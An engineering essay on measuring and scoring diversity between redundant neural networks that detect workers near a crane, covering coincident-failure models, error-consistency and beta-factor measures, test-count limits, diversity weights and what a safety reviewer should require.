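Littlewood and Miller (1989), in *Conceptual modeling of coincident failures in multiversion software*, extended the model to programs that developers write by deliberately different methods. An input that is hard under method A may be easy under method B, so each method has its own difficulty, θ_A and θ_B. The joint failure rate becomes

P(both fail) = (mean of θ_A) × (mean of θ_B) + covariance of θ_A and θ_B.

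Covariance is positive if inputs that are hard for one method tend to be hard for the other, and negative if they tend to be easy for the other. Because covariance, unlike variance, can be negative, two networks made by different methods can in theory fail together less often than they would if their failures were independent.

The next table shows this for two methods with the same miss rates as before, 1% in easy scenes and 41% in hard ones. Only the number of A's hard scenes that are also hard for B changes.

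| Share of A's hard scenes that are also hard for B | Scenes in which both miss the worker |
|---|---|
| All | 1.69% |
| Half | 0.89% |
| One in ten, as chance would give | 0.25% |
| None | 0.09% |

In this model, a method is the set of constraints on how developers make a program. For a network, the nearest equivalent is everything the developer fixes before training starts: the data, labels, pretrained base, teacher model, training objective, architecture and settings. The random starting weights then determine which of the method's possible networks training produces. Two networks that differ only in their starting weights share a method, and on average such pairs fail together at least as often as they would if their failures were independent. A second company provides a second method only if it changes some of these choices, and the experiments with images suggest that changing the data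 affects which inputs are hard more than changing the architecture does.

It is still hard to find two methods that fail together less often than independent ones would. Ghanem points out that the covariance cannot be negative if one underlying difficulty affects both methods, as darkness does for any two camera networks. A negative covariance requires opposite weaknesses, such as a radar that misses people beside steel containers and a camera that misses people in grey overalls. Ghanem also distinguishes learned checks from fixed ones, which need not share a network's blind spots for the faults they cover. By this reasoning, the light beam differs more from the first network than any second network would.

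Negative dependence occurs in real programs, though not always for useful reasons. After the three-country reactor project, researchers switched individual faults in the programs on and off and measured how often each pair of faults caused failures together. Bishop reports that some pairs coincided far more often than by chance and others far less. In the strongly negative cases, one program's wrong answer was always 1 and the other's was always 0, so they could never both be wrong about the same input.

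The crane's networks could produce the same pattern. If one network's only errors are false alarms and the other's only errors are missed workers, their errors never coincide and are negatively correlated. But the second network adds no safety, because the first already detects every worker. The engineer should therefore count only missed workers, in scenes that contain a worker, and count false alarms separately.

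Both formulas also describe the average over many possible pairs, but the crane has only one. That pair can be much better or worse than the average, so the engineer has to measure it.

### Five ways to report one count

Suppose that an engineer tests two networks on 10,000 scenes, each with a worker in it. Each network misses 500 workers, and 200 of those are the same. Independence predicts 25 shared misses (500 × 500 ÷ 10,000). There are several ways to turn these counts into a measure:

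- The joint failure rate is the number of shared misses divided by the number of scenes, here 2%.
- The beta factor is the share of one network's misses that the other repeats, here 200 ÷ 500 = 0.4. (Machida uses α for this quantity and β for something else.)
- The dependency factor, which Bishop uses, is the number of shared misses divided by the number that independence predicts, here 8.
- The error correlation is the joint rate minus the rate predicted by independence, divided by √[*p*₁(1 − *p*₁)*p*₂(1 − *p*₂)], where *p*₁ and *p*₂ are the two miss rates. Here it is 0.0175 ÷ 0.0475, or about 0.37.
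- Error consistency starts from the share of scenes in which both networks are right or both are wrong, here 94%. Independent networks with the same accuracy would score 90.5%. The measure is the excess divided by the largest possible excess, (0.94 − 0.905) ÷ (1 − 0.905), which is again about 0.37.

*Beyond accuracy* (Geirhos, Meding and Wichmann, 2020) introduced error consistency to compare networks with each other and with people. It applies Cohen's kappa, a statistic that psychologists use to measure agreement between two raters. A value of 0 means no more agreement than chance, and 1 means that the two always succeed and fail on the same inputs.

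For the crane's operator, adding the second network reduces the number of missed workers from 500 to 200, a factor of 2.5. If the two networks failed independently, the number would have fallen by a factor of 20, to 25.

The measures can give very different results when one network is much better than the other. For example, network A might miss 500 workers and network B only 50, all of whom A also misses.

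| Measure | Even pair: 500 and 500 misses, 200 shared | Uneven pair: 500 and 50 misses, 50 shared |
|---|---|---|
| Joint failure rate | 2% | 0.5% |
| Beta factor of the better network | 0.4 | 1.0 |
| Dependency factor | 8 | 20 |
| Error correlation | 0.37 | 0.31 |
| Error consistency | 0.37 | 0.17 |
| Reduction in misses compared with the better network alone | 2.5 times | None |

Correlation and consistency make the uneven pair look more diverse, although network A is useless as a backup to B. Both measures are low only because the two miss rates are so different, and 0.17 is the highest consistency that these rates allow. The problem is clear from the beta factor of the better network. But a pair that is bad overall can also have a low beta factor, so the engineer should report it together with the joint failure rate, which determines the worker's safety.

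Nogueira and colleagues add a test of whether the excess could be due to chance. For the even pair, the number of shared misses would usually fall within about 10 of the expected 25 by chance, so 200 is far too many for chance to explain. Their statistic grows with the number of tests, so even a very weak dependence can produce a large value if there are enough tests. The beta factor is therefore needed to judge how much the dependence matters.

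The beta factor is harder to measure for good networks because they miss fewer workers. If a network's partner repeats 200 of its 500 misses, the estimate is 0.4, with a 95% confidence interval of roughly 0.36 to 0.44. If a better network misses only five workers and its partner repeats two of those misses, the estimate is still 0.4, but the interval runs from about 0.05 to 0.85.

### What consistency has revealed

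Geirhos and colleagues compared 16 convolutional networks, all trained on ImageNet, on ordinary photographs and three kinds of altered picture: line drawings, silhouettes, and images that gave one object the surface texture of another. On all three kinds of altered picture, the networks agreed with each other more than people agreed with each other. The highest consistency, 0.793, was between two networks from different design families, one with 18 layers and the other with 121. Networks from the same family agreed more on average, but the difference was small compared with the overall level of agreement.

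People and the networks made quite different errors. On the pictures with swapped textures, ResNet-50, a standard network, had an average consistency of 0.068 with human observers, compared with 0.331 between the observers. This supports having a person watch the crane's camera pictures, since their misses might be close to independent of the networks'. But consistency was higher for silhouettes. The observers also saw single pictures in an experiment, and a guard who has watched an empty floor for six hours may be much less reliable.

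Error consistency doesn't account for which wrong answer each network gives. This doesn't matter when the only answers are "person" and "clear", but it can matter for a network that sorts objects into many classes, because two different wrong answers still reveal a disagreement, and the crane can stop when its networks disagree. *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (Goel, Strüber and colleagues, 2025) therefore extends the measure to count different wrong answers as disagreement. The extended measure, called CAPA, also uses the probability that each model gives to every answer instead of only its first choice. Like error consistency, it corrects for accuracy.

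For a multiple-choice test, CAPA calculates how often two models would agree if each drew its answers at random according to its own probabilities. It then subtracts the agreement expected from two independent models that give the right answer the same average probability as the real ones do and spread the rest evenly over the wrong answers. Finally, it divides the difference by its largest possible value.

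Goel and colleagues applied CAPA to 130 language models on two large sets of questions, comparing each model with others of similar accuracy from different developers. The more accurate models made more similar mistakes, and the difficulty of the questions explained little of the trend. Kim and colleagues had found a similar trend with a simpler measure. Mistakes in the answer keys could inflate both results, and language models are very different from a network that detects workers. Still, it would be unwise to assume that two networks will remain as different after both companies release better versions.

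### How many tests are enough

If two networks never fail together in *n* independent tests, their joint failure rate may still be above zero. The 95% upper confidence limit on that rate is about 3/*n*, because a true rate of *p* gives a (1 − *p*)ⁿ chance of seeing no joint failure, and that chance falls to 5% when *p* is about 3/*n*. Showing with 95% confidence that two networks fail together less than once in 100,000 demands therefore takes about 300,000 representative tests with no joint failure, or about 474,000 with one.

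Higher confidence requires more testing. Littlewood and colleagues give 4,600 failure-free demands for 99% confidence that the failure rate is below one in 1,000, and 46,000 for one in 10,000. They report that the software-based protection system at Britain's Sizewell B reactor completed a test of this kind, so a well-funded project can run this many tests if a computer can simulate the demands.

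Real demands on the crane are much rarer. If people cross its path 20 times a day, it takes about 41 years to collect 300,000 crossings, and five months to collect the 3,000 needed for a limit of one in 1,000.

In the model that Littlewood and colleagues use, a single demand covers the whole event as it develops over time, so each crossing is one test. The engineer therefore has 1,200 tests, which support a limit of only one in 400. A camera that takes 25 pictures a second records 250 during a ten-second crossing, or 300,000 over 1,200 crossings. These pictures are not independent tests, because those from one crossing are nearly identical. If both networks miss a worker in one picture, they are likely to miss the same worker in the next.

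Measuring the beta factor and multiplying it by the first network's miss rate doesn't reduce the number of demands needed either. If one network misses one worker in 1,000, and its partner repeats fewer than 1% of those misses, the joint rate is below one in 100,000. Showing that the beta factor is below 1% takes about 300 misses by the first network, with none repeated by its partner. At one miss per 1,000 demands, that takes about 300,000 demands, the same as before.

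The remaining shortcut is to assume that two networks fail independently because no joint failure has appeared. Butler and Finelli (1991), in *The Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification of Life-Critical Software Reliability*, describe two programs that each fail once in 100,000 hours. If they were independent, they would fail together about once in ten billion hours. If the real rate were once in ten million, a test lasting 100 years would most likely still show no joint failure. An engineer who took this as proof of independence would underestimate the joint failure rate by a factor of about a thousand.

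Butler and Finelli conclude that experiments can disprove independence but cannot establish it at the very low failure rates required of aircraft. Their argument is convincing for those rates, but it matters less for a crane that is allowed up to one joint failure in 1,000 demands, because the engineer can test the pair of networks directly without assuming independence.

After a network is retrained, the count largely has to start again. Littlewood and colleagues recommend, as a precaution, treating a program as new after every correction, because the correction may have introduced another fault. The precaution is more justified for networks, since retraining can change every weight. For example, the network that Bloomfield and colleagues retrained began to fail on some cases it had previously got right. If its partner already failed on some of those cases, the pair would have new joint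 failures even though the retrained network had improved overall.

### When conditions change

All these limits apply only to the conditions of the test. In Eckhardt and Lee's formula, the averages depend on how often each input occurs as well as on how hard it is. Suppose half the lamps in the waste store fail, and hard scenes go from 10% of the total to 50%. The networks and the difficulty of each scene are unchanged, but the miss rate for one network rises from 5% to 21%, and the joint rate rises from 1.7% to 8.4%. The joint rate rises proportionally more than the single rate, so even the beta factor increases, from 0.34 to 0.40.

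The altered pictures that Geirhos and colleagues used are a more severe change. The networks averaged about 54% correct on silhouettes, compared with around 96% on ordinary photographs. They still had a strong tendency to get the same altered pictures wrong, so changing the pictures did not make their errors independent. The 2026 comparison of brain scans, in which all six networks shared some errors, may be a milder case, since the test scans seem to have differed from the training scans. An engineer would most like to know how often a given pair of networks fails together in service before and after a change, but neither experiment measured this.

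An engineer who expects a change can test for it. If crouching workers make up 2% of real crossings, the test can include far more of them and give each one less weight in the average. This gets more information from the same number of tests, but the engineer must already know that crouching matters and roughly how often it happens. Otherwise the test may have the same gap as the training data. Wrong labels can also hide failures. If the people who labelled the test pictures also marked workers with hidden heads as "clear", every shared miss of such a worker would count as a success for both networks.

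The strongest reason to keep some judgement about causes alongside measurement is that a test can miss a shared weakness that the engineer has good reason to expect. Suppose two pairs each complete 3,000 crossings without a joint failure. One pair is two networks trained on the same photographs, in which nobody crouches, and the other is a network and the light beam. The test supports the same upper limit for both, one joint failure in 1,000 crossings, but the engineer has good reason to expect the first pair to fail together when somebody crouches and no such reason for the second.

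Estimates based on judgement about causes have a poor record, though. Knight and Leveson found that programs written by separate programmers did not fail independently, although that had seemed a reasonable assumption. A sensible rule would be to lower the claim for a pair when a shared cause is known, but never to raise it above what the tests support because of a list of differences. Knowledge of a shared cause can also guide the next test. Asking someone to crouch on the floor 50 times, with the crane's power locked off, would probably reveal more about the first pair than another 3,000 ordinary crossings.

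## Setting weights and a pass mark for neural networks

An engineer can count joint failures only after somebody has built both networks. Before that, someone has to decide what the second network should be and which differences are worth paying for. A scored list could help with those decisions, but the nuclear regulator's list would need new entries, weights and a new pass mark.

### Lists that engineers have proposed

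Morikawa and Matsubara ask that redundant learned components differ either in their inputs and intended functions, or in their models, training data and development teams. Delseny, Gabreau and colleagues (2021), in *Machine Learning in Certified Systems*, list five differences and the fault that each should guard against. Different training data guard against corrupted or noisy data, different kinds of model against the weaknesses of one kind, and different frameworks against faults in the development software. Different sensors guard against local weaknesses of a component, and different hardware against hardware failures. The group, which included engineers from Airbus, Renault and the French railway SNCF, sets no weights and leaves open how to assess dissimilarity. It also notes that engineers mostly use machine learning where no conventional method performs as well, so it is hard to find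 a really different component to pair with a learned one.

Kharchenko and Odarushchenko (2024), in *Trustworthy AI Systems from Untrustworthy Components*, cite the NRC's 2010 report but do not adapt its table. They suggest varying how developers construct and train the networks and which datasets they use, but leave classifying AI diversity as "an independent task". They also warn that different hardware and programming languages do not protect against uncertain behaviour in the model. They calculate the reduction in risk without assigning points. If 10% of inputs can put a single network into an uncertain or unsafe state, and only 2% do so to both networks, the second network reduces the risk by a factor of five.

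*Runway Sign Classifier* (Dmitriev, Schumann and colleagues, 2023) describes a pair of networks designed to a list of this kind. They are part of a system that reads airport signs from an aircraft's camera. Aviation standards grade software by how serious its failure would be, with level A the most demanding. The team wanted to reach level C by combining two networks that each met only level D with a monitor that withholds the answer when they disagree. The networks had to have different architectures, datasets, programming languages, hardware, developers and testers. The pair had to meet every requirement, so the team did not add up points.

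The pictures for the two networks came from different flight simulators, but both collections had to meet the same requirements. These covered three airports, four kinds of weather and four times of day, none of which was night. The two collections could therefore have no pictures in common and still both lack night scenes. The requirements also included nothing about pretrained weights and set no limit on how often both networks could be wrong together.

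Newer lists don't assign weights either. *A Byzantine Fault Tolerance Approach towards AI Safety* (deVadoss and Artzt, 2025) recommends different algorithms, architectures, hardware, interconnections, training data and vendors. Ghanem's list comes closest to being complete, with six kinds of shared dependency and a test for each. It is the only one of these lists to mention base weights and teacher models. None of them has a separate entry for labels.

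No list from 2025 or 2026 seems to give points and a pass mark for pairs of networks. The closest work may be *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models* (2026), which links an inferred measure of diversity to shared errors. Each model answers every question five times, so two models give up to 25 pairs of answers per question. The paper measures failure as the share of pairs with the same wrong answer, among those in which at least one model is wrong. New tests would be needed to find out whether anything similar works for networks that detect people.

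### Weights from experts or from common practice

The quickest way to get weights is to ask experts to rank the differences, as Preckshot did in 1994. The Oak Ridge team later turned such rankings into numbers by giving one share to the lowest-ranked criterion, two to the next, and so on, then dividing each criterion's shares by the total. Five criteria have 15 shares in total, so their weights, from highest rank to lowest, are 0.333, 0.267, 0.200, 0.133 and 0.067.

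Experts can use their knowledge of the causes of failure, including those too rare to show up in tests, but they may repeat old assumptions. Preckshot ranked different companies first among the human criteria, and recent work on language models gives little support for ranking different AI vendors as highly. In *Agent Behavioral Contracts II* (2026), replacing one of two copies of a model with a different model weakened the association between the pair's failures in all six comparisons. Choosing the replacement from another vendor brought no consistent further benefit, although the experiment included only one model from the same vendor and one from another. *Do More Roles or Larger Models Improve LLM Fact-Checking?* (2026) found that an auditor from a different model family shared no fewer errors with the model it checked than one from the same family.

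*The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) reports that forecasting errors by models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google had correlations of 0.74 to 0.82 over 568 questions. This probably overstates the problem, because errors can match even when the forecasts are sensible. For example, two forecasters who give every coin toss a 50% chance will always have the same errors. Still, the other two results make it hard to defend a high weight for the company's name.

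Weights can also be based on common practice. The Oak Ridge team gave more weight to attributes that surveyed designs used more often. This was reasonable because the engineers behind those designs had to protect against common-cause failure, but most people who combine neural networks want better average accuracy with little extra work. *Diverse Lottery Tickets Boost Ensemble from a Single Pretrained Model* (2022) describes averaging networks with the same architecture but different parameters as the most standard method. Developers can make such networks by repeating the training with a new random seed, which requires no new design or photographs.

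Suppose, with invented figures, that 18 of 20 surveyed teams used new seeds, nine used different architectures and two collected separate data. Weights based on how many teams used each difference would make a new seed worth nine times as much as separate data. New seeds would get the most credit because they are the easiest difference to introduce.

### Weights from measurement

The third source is a measurement of how much each difference reduces shared errors. Kim and colleagues did something close to this for language models, using regression to estimate the effect of each feature while holding the others constant. Features such as developer, architecture, size and accuracy explained between 34% and 62% of the variation in how often two models agreed on wrong answers, depending on the dataset. A table based on such features would therefore leave at least a third of the variation unexplained.

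The best-known comparison of image networks is still the one Gontijo-Lopes and colleagues published in 2021. The table gives the share of pictures that only one network in a pair got right, for their standard network and 50 others with accuracies between 74% and 78%. The averages come from their published results for each network.

| What changed | Networks compared | Range of pictures only one got right | Average |
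|---|---|---|---|
| Random starting weights | 1 | 8.5% | 8.5% |
| Training settings | 26 | 8.5% to 11.3% | 9.5% |
| Architecture | 17 | 10.3% to 14.7% | 11.7% |
| Training objective | 2 | 12.5% to 12.8% | 12.6% |
| Training data | 4 | 12.5% to 23.0% | 18.4% |

These figures also give an estimate of joint failure. Add the two error rates, subtract the share of pictures that only one network got right, and halve the result. The standard network and its retrained twin both failed on about 19% of the pictures, and the most different pair on about 13%. Independent failures would give about 6%. The beta factor thus fell from about 0.83 to 0.53. (Counts elsewhere in the paper imply lower joint rates, but in the same order.)

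The nuclear rank formula turns this order into weights of 0.333 for training data, 0.267 for the objective, 0.200 for architecture, 0.133 for settings and 0.067 for starting weights. The networks that the two companies trained on the same photographs of the waste store would score 0.400, because they differ in architecture, settings and starting weights. A pair with separate photographs and different starting weights, but the same architecture, settings and objective, would also score 0.400, so the formula cannot distinguish a pair that shares its data from one that shares nearly everything else.

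If the two companies also use different training objectives, their score rises to 0.667, well above that of the pair with separate photographs. Both of their networks could still miss the crouching worker.

Part of the problem is double counting. A new architecture always comes with new starting weights and usually with new settings, so the 11.7% for architecture already includes their effects. Scoring only the highest-ranked difference would avoid this and put the pair with separate photographs ahead by 0.333 to 0.200. But then a pair would get no credit for changing the architecture as well as the data, even if that helped.

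Evenly spaced scoring weights also hide how much the steps differ in size. The average rises by one percentage point from new starting weights to new settings, and by almost six from a new objective to new data. The scoring weights could follow the measured averages instead, but then someone has to choose a zero point. It could be an exact copy of the network, which would never disagree with the original, or a retrained copy, on the grounds that anyone would at least retrain the network.

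| What changed | Weight by rank | Measured weight, if a copy scores zero | Measured weight, if a retrained twin scores zero |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random starting weights | 0.067 | 0.14 | 0 |
| Training settings | 0.133 | 0.16 | 0.05 |
| Architecture | 0.200 | 0.19 | 0.18 |
| Training objective | 0.267 | 0.21 | 0.23 |
| Training data | 0.333 | 0.30 | 0.54 |

Both measured columns use the same measurements, but separate training data are worth about twice as much as a new seed in one column and more than half of all the points in the other. For a safety case, the retrained twin seems the better zero point because the credit is meant to justify doing more than retraining, but this is a choice that the experiment cannot settle.

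### How far to trust the 2021 order

Training data ranks first because of results from four networks, but three of them also had a different objective. Those three learned to match pictures with captions, while the standard network learned from category labels. The fourth was a transformer trained with labels on a larger collection that includes the standard network's pictures. It differed from the standard network on 12.5% of the test pictures, less than the 14.7% for a transformer trained only on the standard collection. It is therefore unclear how much separate data contribute on their own.

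Later work suggests that the order is less general. In *Downstream Datasets Make Surprisingly Good Pretraining Corpora*, language models made less similar mistakes when their pretraining data differed, but combining two such models was not significantly better than combining two with the same pretraining. The value of a new seed also depends on where training starts. *Diverse Lottery Tickets* reports only marginal gains from retraining one pretrained language model with new seeds, because the training usually moves the weights very little. In *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, adding a judge that differed only in its training seed raised the effective number of independent judges by just 0.11.

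*Deep Ensembles for Low-Data Transfer Learning* (2020) had already found that, with little training data, starting from several pretrained networks was better than retraining from one. The crane's developers are also short of photographs, so this result may be more relevant to them than the 2021 order.

A project with enough money could measure its own weights. Suppose the crane's developers collect two sets of photographs, choose two architectures, and pretrain each architecture on two different public collections. Training each of the eight resulting recipes five times with different seeds gives 40 networks, or 780 possible pairs. In 100 of those pairs, only the photographs and the seed differ. Comparing their average beta factor with that of the 80 pairs made from one recipe shows how much separate photographs help. The developers can make this comparison separately for pairs with the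 same pretraining and pairs with different pretraining, to see whether the benefit changes.

They should count only missed workers and use scenes from the store. If they plan to install two of the 40 networks, they no longer need the weights, because they can choose the pair with the fewest joint misses and confirm the result on fresh scenes. Weights are useful mainly for the next project, where people have to decide what to build before there is anything to test.

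### Why the points do not simply add up

Adding points is valid only if every difference removes some shared failures, whatever else the two networks have in common. That can be false when the networks share a pretrained base. Suppose two networks use the same frozen extractor, but developers train the final layers on different photographs, with different objectives, settings and starting weights. Scored by rank, the pair gets 0.800 out of 1. But both networks inherit the extractor's mistakes, so they may differ as little as the networks with shared frozen weights in the medical experiments by Choi and colleagues.

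The arithmetic is similar when the shared base causes only some of the misses. Suppose, with invented figures, that each network misses 1% of workers. Faults in the base cause 0.4 percentage points of this, and both networks miss the same workers as a result. If one tenth of the remaining 0.6 points also overlap, both networks miss 0.46% of workers. A new architecture that halved the remaining overlap would reduce this only to 0.43%. With separate bases, and one tenth of all misses overlapping, it would fall to 0.1%. A new architecture therefore helps very little while the networks share a base.

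Points can also fail if one network depends on the other while they run. *Cross-Model Agreement as a Deployment-Time Reliability Signal for Automatic Polyp Segmentation* (Gupta and Singla, 2026) tested whether disagreement with a second network reveals bad outlines of polyps in 1,223 images of the bowel. It measured the chance that a bad outline gets less agreement than a good one, where 0.5 is no better than guessing and 1 is perfect.

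| Second network | Measure |
|---|---|
| Same architecture, trained separately | 0.923 |
| A transformer, trained separately | 0.960 |
| A large medical network, guided by the first network's outline | 0.863 |

The medical network had a very different architecture and a different origin, so it would have earned many points. But it searched only inside a box drawn around the first network's answer, and it did worse than a retrained copy. The box may not fully explain this, since the medical network was also the only one of the three not trained on the project's own polyp images. Images with an empty outline also raise all three scores, because they are easy to recognise as failures. Without them, the measure fell to 0.876 for the transformer and 0.783 for the retrained copy.

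The same arrangement would be dangerous on a crane. The second network would examine only the parts of the picture where the first had detected a person, so it would have nothing to examine when the first missed someone.

*How Stable Is a PNT Resilience Score?* (2026), a study of ratings for navigation and timing systems, suggests a way to avoid some of this false credit. It groups sources that fail together and counts effective groups instead of sources. The effective number is 1 divided by the sum of the squares of each group's share of the sources. With four networks, three from one pretrained base and one from another, it is 1 ÷ (0.75² + 0.25²), or 1.6. Counting two networks from the same base as one is too harsh if further training has removed many of the inherited faults, but it is a sensible assumption until someone has tested the pair.

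So a replacement table should begin with minimum conditions, and a pair should meet them before anyone adds points:

1. Each network has its own input and does not use the other's output or internal results.
2. The networks have no pretrained base or teacher model in common.
3. Their photographs and labels come from separate collection plans and separate labelling instructions.
4. Each network is accurate enough to be worth having as a backup.

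Few pairs would pass, because many pretrained networks have learned from some of the same web pictures, and two good sets of photographs may be unaffordable. Gupta and Singla's results also show that a retrained copy with the same architecture can still reveal many failures. The analyst should therefore not ban a pair that breaks the second or third condition, but should give it no credit for diversity beyond what tests of the pair support, and should keep the light beam. Breaking the first condition is more serious, because good test results in clean air are weak evidence of how a pair will perform when dust covers a shared lens.

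### What a pass mark could mean

A pair of digital systems that scores 271, the nuclear pass mark, is about as diverse, by that scoring method, as systems that other engineers had already chosen. No comparable public record seems to exist for accepted pairs of neural networks. The runway sign system was a research demonstration, and one example would not give a useful average. An average of ordinary machine-learning projects would be worse than no pass mark, because it would mostly reflect how popular it is to retrain with new random seeds.

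The pass mark could instead come from the harm the system must prevent. Suppose the crane's operator will accept both networks missing the same worker at most once in 1,000 crossings. If the better network misses 1% of workers, the beta factor must be no more than 0.1. If a later version misses only 0.2%, the beta factor can be as high as 0.5. No single diversity score would suit both cases, because better networks need less diversity to reach the same joint failure rate.

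A fixed pass mark for diversity could reject the safer pair of networks. *Pathologies of Predictive Diversity in Deep Ensembles* (2023) found that the best ensembles combined the most accurate networks, whose predictions were less diverse.

Nogueira and colleagues measure the improvement a group of programs achieves as a percentage of the improvement expected if the programs failed independently. The two networks that each missed 500 workers and shared 200 of those misses would score 63%, because the second network prevents 300 misses and an independent one would have prevented 475. This is a good way to judge whether the second network was worth the money. It should not be the only pass mark, because two very poor networks could score 90% and still miss far too many workers, so Nogueira and colleagues also report absolute reliability.

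Some evidence suggests that measured overlap predicts the benefit of a second model. *Do More Roles or Larger Models Improve LLM Fact-Checking?* compared six arrangements of models. The arrangement whose errors were least consistent with those of the judge it replaced (0.34) gained 10 points, while the most consistent (0.65) gained 3. Six arrangements are too few to set a threshold, but a larger experiment of this kind could set one.

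Testing might still establish a pass mark for the points. An independent laboratory could score a hundred pairs of networks, measure their joint failures on one task, and find the score above which nearly every pair met the limit. The mark would apply only to similar tasks and conditions, because a change such as half the lamps in the waste store failing would alter the joint failure rate without altering the points for declared differences. Until this work is done, points are good enough for deciding which second network to build, but not for deciding whether the finished pair is safe.

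### What a reviewer should require

For every credit, the reviewer should ask which shared failure the difference is supposed to stop. "Different architecture" is too vague, because an applicant can claim it without expecting any particular benefit. A named failure can be checked. The crane's developers might submit something like this:

| Claimed difference | Failure it should stop | Test that could disprove the claim |
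|---|---|---|
| Separate photographs | Neither network has learned from crouching workers | Film staged crouches that neither company has seen, and count the joint misses |
| Separate labelling instructions | Both networks learn to report "clear" when a worker's head is hidden | Ask a third team to label such scenes, then run both networks on them |
| Different architectures | Both networks mistake a half-hidden worker for the background | Hide more and more of a worker behind a container, and compare where each network fails |
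| Different compilers | One bug changes the output of both networks | Run each network through both compilers and compare the outputs |

The difference should get no credit if the developers cannot name a failure. It should also lose its credit if the test shows that both networks fail on the same scenes, even if the difference is real.

The reviewer also needs proof of training provenance from both companies, and should assume a shared origin wherever the records have a gap. A supplier's statement that its network is "independently developed" is not enough, since the supplier may not know what went into a base model it downloaded.

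Joint failures should come next, measured on scenes that neither company used for training or for choosing its final network. The reviewer should ask for the raw counts: how many separate crossings the test included, how many workers each network missed, and how many both missed. These matter because a beta factor of 0.1 based on ten misses is very weak evidence. The counts should also be separate for each condition that matters, such as dust, poor light and crouching, because a good average can hide a condition in which both networks nearly always fail.

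All of this applies only to the versions that the developers tested. Morikawa and Matsubara conclude that the whole system needs validating again after any retraining, because engineers cannot trace a change in the network's weights to its effects closely enough to retest only one part. The reviewer likewise needs to score the pair again rather than copy the old worksheet. Suppose the second company wants to reduce false alarms, and retrains its network on labels produced by the first company's network. The companies, chips and architectures have not changed, so the pair keeps most of its points. But the second network has now been trained on the first one's mistakes, and both may miss workers whom one of them used to detect. The reviewer would discover this only by asking for a new provenance record and running the joint tests again, including the scenes that the old pair had passed.
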